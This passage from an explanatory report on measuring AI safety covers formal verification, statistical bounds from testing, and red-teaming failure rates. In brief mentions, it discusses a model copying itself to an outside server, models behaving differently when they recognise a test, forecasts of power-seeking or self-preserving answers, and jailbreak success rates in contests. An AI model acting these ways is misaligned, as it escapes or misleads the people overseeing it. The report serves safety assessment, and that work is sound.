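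Proving something useful about the network itself is much harder. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library and supports formal verification in general, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a small language model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large for verification tools. A proof that simplifies the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would be about a different system from the one that runs. Researchers have verified some neural networks, but usually restricted kinds, and against specifications about how outputs relate to inputs.

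Guaranteed safe AI can avoid this problem by checking each output before it takes effect, as the short program does for the power line. Nobody then needs to understand how the network works. This approach works well when people can state in advance which actions are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest some early targets, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) also describes formal methods as a possible source of guaranteed boundaries on AI systems.

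For a developer about to release a model, the most realistic use of proof is to verify the limits around the model. The developer might prove that the software containing the model never lets it open a network connection or read the files that store its own parameters. This would be strong evidence against some kinds of misalignment, such as the model copying itself to an outside server, but it would not help determine whether the model's answers help someone plan a poisoning, because those answers leave through a channel the developer opened on purpose.

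Another possibility is to translate what a network has learned into readable code and verify the code. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a real alternative but warn that it may be harder than building a world model. For example, any program that plays chess well is much more complicated than the rules of chess, which fit on a page.

Developers could also use AI to write verified conventional software and deploy that instead of the AI system. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but doesn't think it can replace other safety work. Machine learning would still outperform conventional software at many tasks, so companies would keep deploying it. A system that only gives advice is also easy to turn into one that acts, because a customer can write a loop that repeatedly asks for the best next action and carries it out.

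### Wrong specifications and wrong proofs

Littlewood and Strigini raised two problems with relying on proofs. The specification may fail to capture what people need, and the proof may contain a mistake.

Proof checkers have greatly reduced the second problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so experts can examine it thoroughly. The remaining risk is an error in whatever the checker takes as given, such as the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proofs. Verifying compiled code removes one source of error because, as Leip points out, the proof no longer depends on the compiler being free of bugs. But attackers have still broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

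The specification problem is worse for general-purpose AI than for the software Littlewood and Strigini considered. For example, a developer might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to determine what a neural network believes. A third option is a measurable proxy for harm, such as whether an answer names a substance on a list of poisons. A capable system trained to be helpful may find harmful answers that pass this test, for example by describing a poison without naming it.

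Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and offer several replies. When engineers can't write a specification for one part of a system, they can write one for the whole. For example, they can define a collision mathematically even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Engineers can also choose a rule that is stricter than necessary, like the 93-megawatt limit for the power line. AI systems may help by proposing and criticising specifications, and by finding cases in which two candidate specifications conflict. Finally, most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so abandoning proof wouldn't remove the difficulty of writing one.

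The first of these replies is convincing for cars, because a collision physically involves the car. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, because any harm from an answer comes later, through the reader's decisions. A specification for the whole system would therefore have to cover the reader too.

### The gap between the model and the world

Andrew Dickson raised a broader objection in an essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that any guarantee about an AI system in the physical world will be about a simplified and uncertain representation of it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's side, quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but had not proved that the landing would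 succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of the world in enough detail for a proof.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that a developer who proves a system safe relative to a world model must still convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather the developer spent that time directly on threat modelling, asking what the dangers are and why they would or wouldn't cause harm. One published proposal would require DNA synthesisers to verify that any DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such verification would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

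*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model needs to be true but doesn't need to be exact. A model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the real figure is 20 or 49. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for much that can't. Similarly, the power line's engineers only need to be right that total demand won't rise by more than 5 megawatts in a minute. They don't need to predict the demand itself.

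This answers Dickson's point about starting conditions, but more cautious assumptions can make a system less useful. If the engineers aren't sure about 5 megawatts and allow for a rise of 60 instead, the proof still works, but the program must keep the reading at 38 megawatts or less, which leaves most of the line's capacity unused. Allowing for human behaviour can restrict a system so much that it is no longer worth using. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as able to behave in any way within a given range, and proving safety for every behaviour in that range. If the range includes everything a reader might do with an answer about chemistry, hardly any useful answer will pass, but if it leaves out poisoning, the proof doesn't cover the danger that matters. The model also omits dangers that nobody thought of, and checking within the model can't reveal them.

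In the DNA dispute, the difficulty of a proof depends on how much it claims. A proof that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens needs almost no biology. It is probably feasible, and it would make some attacks harder. Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof that no sequence the machine accepts could ever hurt anyone is a thousand years away. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the narrow version as a near-term task, but they also include an ambitious one, in which an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

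They also argue, against the objection, that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least lets a regulator examine those beliefs. This is an advantage over an informal assurance, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are more likely to be true.

### Shorter guarantees and designs made for proof

Dickson also expects that any guarantees about the physical world will cover only short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as something a developer can plan for. A system could be approved to run for a limited time, and would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. Monitors would compare events with the world model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverged.

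For the power line, a daily renewal would turn a 59% guarantee for a year into a 99.86% guarantee for each day. This reduces the yearly risk only if the engineers inspect the meter and switches every time. If they renew the approval without inspecting, the 365 daily risks add up to the same yearly total.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than that the advanced controller will always keep it safe. This suits power lines and robots, which have safe states to return to, but not the publication of instructions for a weapon, which nobody can take back.

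These designs are part of a more general reply to the complaint that modern AI is too complicated to verify. Engineers can make verification a requirement from the start and build only what they can verify, rather than search for a proof about a finished system. Dalrymple and colleagues want formal methods to shape how developers train AI components, and would replace some neural networks with conventional code that comes with its own proof. Checking a design and its proof is easy, even though finding them may be very hard. Developers could also reuse a specification and world model for later systems, so each new verification should take less work.

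Designing for verification shifts the difficulty to the developer, who may have to accept a less capable product. This is normal in aviation, where an engineer who can't show that a component is safe has to choose another. It is unclear whether an AI company would accept a less capable product when its competitors don't have to. Hatfield-Dodds' doubt that verified software can compete with machine learning is strongest on this point.

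### Impossibility results

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have asked whether such proof is impossible in principle, with arguments that go back to two theorems. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing showed a few years later that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

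In June 2026 the US standards institute NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI. NIST presents it as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems. The proof counts against the idea that a developer can permanently settle a system's security before release, but not against guarantees with an expiry date and a monitor, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. Theorems in Gödel's tradition limit what one set of rules can establish about all cases, but they don't rule out a proof about a particular case, such as the program that protects the power line.

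*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under its strict definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

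The simplest version of their proof concerns a system A that checks whether programs always stop. The proof constructs a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs that G always stops, G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops immediately. A safe system can't output that G always stops, because G would then run forever and the output would be false. G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A can never output that answer. A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI in the sense defined.

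The theorem rules out a verifier that never makes a false claim, that people accept as never making one, and that matches human reasoning on every problem. It doesn't rule out a verifier with the first two properties that sometimes answers "don't know". Turing's theorem also permits this kind of partial verification, and Claude's proofs that test programs exit normally at 239 entry points are an example. The theorem's definition of "safe" also has little to do with harm. A system that truthfully explained how to make a nerve agent would count as safe, as would one that declined to answer anything.

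Panigrahy and Sharan find a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, where safety means that programs the system predicts will stop 90% of the time do stop about 90% of the time. But they state that their results don't rule out systems that are safe, trusted and highly capable under looser definitions that would still be useful in practice.

A regulator would have little reason to ask for the combination that the theorem forbids. It could require a limit on the probability of a specified harm, for a specified system, over a specified period, and require the verifier to block any action it can't prove to be within that limit. The verifier would then sometimes block an action that a human could show to be safe. On the power line, this would leave some customers disconnected for a few minutes longer than necessary.

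## Statistical bounds from testing

Testing requires only a way to run the system and a way to recognise a failure, whereas a proof depends on an exact description of the world. Testing gives a weaker conclusion, however, because it can only put an upper limit on how often the system fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each run with the same probability p, and no run affects another. It gets through one run with probability 1 − p, and through n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on p, a statistician looks for the failure rate at which a clean record, meaning one without any failures, would have only a 5% chance:

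(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a developer whose model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure can claim, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

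| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

After 10,000 runs without a failure, we still can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 250,000 times a day, so the last column is not a prediction.

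If n runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes 2.3 times as many runs for the same bound, while lowering the bound tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many. One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, provided that nobody changes the system in response.

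Testing cannot feasibly establish a low enough failure rate when the failure is a catastrophe and the limit applies to a whole deployment. A service with a billion queries a day handles 365 billion a year. To keep the yearly probability of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, the rate per query must be below about 3 in 10 quadrillion. The rule of three then requires about 11 quadrillion test runs without a failure, which would take almost 350 years at a million runs a second.

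### What the 95% refers to

In classical statistics, 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The rule of three uses confidence in this sense. Many people instead read it as a 95% probability that the system's failure rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what was known about the system before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two readings.

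Suppose developers submit 100 models for a test of 10,000 runs. Half of them never fail, and the other half fail slightly more than 3 times in 10,000. All 50 good models pass, along with two or three of the bad ones, so about 95% of the models that pass are good. Now suppose that only 5 of the 100 are good. Those 5 pass, and so do nearly 5 of the 95 bad ones. Each model that passes has the same 95% bound as before, but about half of them have failure rates above it.

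A single developer can cause the same problem by testing many versions and releasing one that passes. If 20 versions all have failure rates slightly above the bound, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. A regulator therefore has to know how many versions the developer tested before relying on the 95% confidence level.

### Starting from no knowledge

The alternative is to calculate the probability that people usually want, using Bayes' theorem. Littlewood and Strigini did this in 1993 for software that runs continuously. Let λ be its unknown failure rate per hour, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). An assessor who knows nothing about the software treats every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem weights each value by e^(−λt₀), which is the chance that software with that rate would have produced such a record.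 Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over these weights gives

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The probability of surviving t more hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀, the number of hours of failure-free testing, hence the rule of thumb about even odds. An assessor needs a billion hours of failure-free testing for even odds that the system will survive another billion, and nine billion hours for 90% odds.

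The formula applies to runs as well as hours. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the chance that the next million will also have none is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. A developer with no other evidence should therefore expect at least one failure on the first day of a service that handles a million requests a day.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that total ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know something about how they built the software. So they asked how probable an assessor would have to consider a million failure-free hours beforehand to reach a probability of 50% after 1,000 hours of testing without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor had to start at about 46%, so the test added only four percentage points to the prior belief.

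They applied similar reasoning to track records. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor who started with no knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an AI company that has released ten models without a disaster, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh release causes one. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it treats each release as a repeat of the same trial, and the eleventh model is likely to be more capable than the first ten.

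### Where testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli use classical statistics to argue that testing cannot feasibly show that such software is reliable enough. They consider a flight-control system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure is about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

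One exception is a system that receives an input only once a month, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. Such a system would need 16 days of testing to meet the same requirement. The testing time depends on how many inputs the system handles in service and how fast engineers can test them.

Language models are closer to this exception than a flight computer is, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A service that handles a billion short queries a day reaches three billion in three days. Running that many tests is much harder when the tasks are long. If each test is an hour of work by an AI agent, three billion tests take about 340,000 years of running time, or 34 years with 10,000 copies.

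Testing also requires judging each answer. A person who spends a minute on each of three billion answers would need about 25,000 working years, so the judge would have to be another program. If that program detects only half of the failures, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, the test gives no bound on failures of that kind.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate components appears to offer a way around these limits. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each output, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each program fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. Nobody could check that figure directly, but testers could check the one-in-a-million rate for each program. An AI developer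 might similarly argue that if a model, a filter and a monitor each miss one attack in a thousand, together they miss one in a billion.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. The same reasoning applies equally well to AI safeguards. An attack in an unusual language, for example, might get past both the model's training and the filter.

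Testing may not reveal the problem either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably record no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

The best-known application of the rule of three is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8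 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A developer can measure frequent harms before release even when it can't measure the worst ones. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test a claim about them.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is correct, but a fleet of that size is hard to distinguish from deployment. The post also quotes Strigini, who concedes that the assumption of an unchanging car in unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but thinks the calculation is still useful as a best case. If a company's claim fails even when every mile counts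 as relevant evidence, the claim is too optimistic.

When Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in 2011, they still believed that there are limits to what anyone can credibly claim about a system before it has been in use, but they would now give much more weight to confidence in a claim, alongside the claim itself. Computers had also become fast enough to simulate very long tests, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the test oracle could be trusted. They clarified that they had never proposed a fixed limit such as 1 failure in 10,000, although others had cited them for one. How far testing can go depends on the system, the evidence available and the money to collect it.

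They also regretted how little anyone had learned from two decades of practice. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Such figures would help justify the prior beliefs on which most of the final confidence rests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor needs a way to use prior belief without inventing it. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Hardly anyone has evidence for that much detail, so analysts tend to choose a convenient curve. When the data contain few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the answer.

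Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior belief that evidence can support. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the RAND problem. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple and well-verified safety system can always stop it. The assessor does not specify how the probability is spread above or below that level.

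Infinitely many complete distributions fit this partial belief. The method looks for the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test, which here is that the car is no worse than a human driver. For a clean record, the worst distribution puts all of the probability at just two points:

1. The 90% sits at exactly 100 times safer than a human. This is the highest failure rate the belief allows, so it makes the clean record as unlikely as possible for a safe car.
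2. The remaining 10% sits just above the human death rate. This is the lowest rate at which the claim is false, so a car that fails the claim is as likely as possible to have a clean record anyway.

The sceptic's doubt is therefore where testing has the most trouble removing it. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the failure rate the assessor believes the developer has achieved, and p the rate in the claim. After n clean miles, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence in the claim of at least

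θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

No distribution that fits the assessor's stated belief can give a lower figure. The worst-case formula for doubt, x + y − xy, comes from the same method of finding the worst belief consistent with a statement.

Zhao and colleagues found that a developer with a prior confidence of 90% needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. This is a quarter of the RAND figure, which was therefore too strict for a developer with good prior evidence. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, so the RAND figure was too lenient for a developer without such evidence.

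Suppose the claim is that the model fails less than once in a million queries, and an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the rate is no higher than one in 100 million. Under the formula, the assessor needs about 755,000 clean runs to be 95% confident in the claim, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. The developer's 10,000 runs raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.1%.

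No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than the assessor's original target, because the worst distribution always puts the 90% probability exactly at that target. A failure also greatly increases the driving required. After a single death, Zhao and colleagues' assessor needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, whereas an assessor who had treated all rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion.

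The largest difficulty is justifying the 90% prior confidence, because the method depends on prior evidence that must come from elsewhere. For a car, that evidence may come from a safety system that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels now wanted is an unsolved problem. The problem is harder for a chatbot, which has no equivalent safety system.

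### Records that leave out the kind of failure

A conservative method can still give an optimistic result if the data lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that a failure happened, not which type.

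Leaving the type of failure out of the log makes no difference until the first failure occurs, but it can make a very large difference afterward. In one scenario, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor whose log omits it.

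With weaker prior evidence, the first assessor can never regain confidence in the monitor. Suppose it is possible that a good monitor sometimes gives false alarms but never misses a danger. A single missed danger is then strong evidence that this monitor isn't good, and no number of later correct decisions will remove that evidence. A log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the miss from the false alarms a good monitor gives.

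AI companies could easily make this mistake, because a language model can fail by refusing a harmless request or by complying with a dangerous one, and an overall error rate combines the two. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with an incomplete log calculate the confidence for every combination of failure types consistent with the log, and use the lowest value.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

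All the methods so far reduce each run to a pass or a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, extracted more information from each test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the behaviour in question. Testers can estimate this by sampling many answers to the query, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

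Most queries have elicitation probabilities close to zero, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. As users send more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. To forecast this rise, Jones and colleagues used a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest expected score follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

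Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore about 1 in 2,400, although no query in the test had a probability close to that.

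The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

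Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. They made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

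Forecasting improves on counting failures. By the rule of three, 900 queries without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 300, and they don't indicate whether failures will appear over 90,000 queries. But a forecast is a best estimate, without the stated confidence that a bound provides. A developer who relies on one can't be sure it isn't too low, as 34% of the forecasts were. Jones and colleagues propose adding estimates of uncertainty.

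The experiments simulated deployments at most about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would have to extend the line much further. All the models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. A straight line that fitted those models may not fit a system that works through long tasks with tools. The queries in the simulated deployment came from the same source as those in the test, and nobody adapted them to get past the model.

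### Tests drawn from real use

Every bound so far assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of real queries are a kind the testers never tried. The 10,000 clean runs limit the failure rate among the other 99% to 0.03%, but every query in the untested 1% could fail. The overall bound is then about 1.03%, more than thirty times higher, and more testing on the other 99% can't bring it below 1%.

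Undersampling does less damage. If long conversations make up 20% of use but only 1% of 10,000 tests, the developer has 100 clean runs on long conversations, which support a bound of 3% on the failure rate in those conversations. The solution is to sample tests from logs of actual use, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but a new model may attract uses that the old logs don't contain. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

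*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) begins to address this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. Its example is a self-driving car that has a clean record in winter and will drive in the same city in summer. Companies tend to either count all the old evidence or discard it. With this method, the assessor instead states a probability that summer is no more dangerous than winter, which is 90% in the example. Weather and traffic data support this judgement, because difficult situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter.

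In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provided as much evidence as about 120 clean summer ones. Added to 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter evidence raised confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%. More winter driving would have added little, because the remaining doubt was mostly about whether winter evidence applied at all. Test evidence would probably carry over much less well for an AI company that moves a model from programmers to hospitals, because the company has no equivalent of weather records to show that the new setting is easier.

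### Independent runs

The rule of three also requires the runs to be independent. If a tester runs each of 100 prompts 100 times, the result is 10,000 runs but only 100 different situations. When the answer to a prompt hardly varies, the bound is 3 in 100 rather than 3 in 10,000. The same applies to thousands of questions generated from one template, or to many steps within one long task.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results may not be independent, a growing failure-free record can eventually lower the worst-case confidence that a system is reliable, under some prior beliefs. Suppose the claim is that a system fails on less than 1% of runs. A system that meets this claim, failing at random once in 10,000 runs on average, has almost no chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure. A system that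 fails more often than claimed, but in long, rare bursts, could easily do so between bursts. A long enough failure-free record therefore fits the second system better than the first.

Salako and Zhao call such testing futile for an assessor who begins with too little confidence. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures gives more confidence than a perfect one, probably because isolated failures are evidence against bursts of failures. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in confidence in 2026, and the fall came later when the assessor had better reasons to believe that the runs were independent. A bound from runs that may be related is therefore about as credible as the argument that they are independent. Testers can strengthen that argument by varying the prompts, resetting the system between runs and spreading the tests over time.

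### No adversary choosing the inputs

A bound on the failure rate from random testing holds for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose their queries deliberately. If one query in a million produces instructions for a weapon, an ordinary user will probably never send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time, which brings the failure rate for that attacker close to 100%. A developer can therefore use the bound for accidental harm and measure resistance to attack separately, by adversarial testing.

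An attacker can succeed by repeating an ordinary query many times. If the query's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the rule of three implies a 95% chance of at least one success in 30,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers can obtain harmful information this way even though no single query reliably produces it. Limiting attempts per user would make the low probability more reassuring, provided that the attacker can't open more accounts.

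Evaluation awareness can break the same assumption. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test runs are not a sample of its behaviour in use, and adding more runs doesn't help.

### An unchanged system

Strictly, the count of clean runs returns to zero whenever the developer changes the system, even to fix a failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault might be. The only direct evidence that a repair worked is a long record of clean runs afterwards.

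Engineers have tried to avoid restarting their tests after each fix by modelling how software improves as they remove faults. The improvement slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data from one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had then reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each showed up only once in 5,000 years of running.

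In 2019, Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to 51 months of data from the self-driving company Waymo, in which human drivers had to take over 528 times. After correcting the models for past errors, they estimated that the car would typically drive 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next takeover. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for safety claims, because the latest update could have made the car far more dangerous and the forecast wouldn't change until the next failure.

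Evidence from testing an old version keeps some value if there is a good argument that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues (2020) extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treated the car itself as unchanging and left updates to future work. For a language model, the argument may be convincing when the developer has only tightened a filter, but it is weak after retraining, which can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

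Frequent updates therefore limit what a developer can show by testing alone. If a service receives a million requests a day and the company replaces the model every week, each version handles at most 7 million requests. Even if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4 in 10 million, and it gets no lower however many years the service runs.

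## Failure rates from red-teaming

Red-teamers search for inputs that make a system fail, whereas random testing estimates how often it fails for ordinary users. Red-teamers usually report the share of their attempts that succeeded, or how much effort the first success took. Both figures depend heavily on how the testers set up the exercise.

### How an exercise produces a number

The organisers first choose scenarios, such as 100 requests for help with a chemical weapon, all of which the model should refuse. They then choose the attackers, who may be employees, paid specialists, members of the public or other AI models. A budget limits the attackers' tries, hours or money, and a judge decides which answers count as successful attacks.

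Suppose a novice's attempt has a 1% chance of getting a useful answer and an expert's has a 5% chance. Suppose also that a strict judge, who counts only complete instructions, accepts half of those answers. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Attacker and judge | Success within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Average tries to first success |
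|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, strict judge | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 200 |
| Novice, lenient judge | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100 |
| Expert, strict judge | 2.5% | 22% | 92% | 40 |
| Expert, lenient judge | 5% | 40% | 99% | 20 |

Because the model is the same in every row, its developer could publish a failure rate of 0.5% and a critic could publish 99%, both honestly. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth try may be much better than their first.

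Results from public contests vary in the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a security startup, includes a contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average, so if everyone had succeeded 2.8% of the time, nearly all the regular participants would have succeeded at least once. The successes probably came mostly from a skilled or persistent minority.

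*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skill more directly. The researchers, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as techniques that get past a model's safeguards on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known components, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same components. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

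An attacker's tools can matter as much as skill. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness (software that organises a model's work) then closed the gap between the models. The test measured ability rather than safeguards, but when a red team uses AI models as attackers, its result may also reflect the quality of its harness.

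### Errors by the judge

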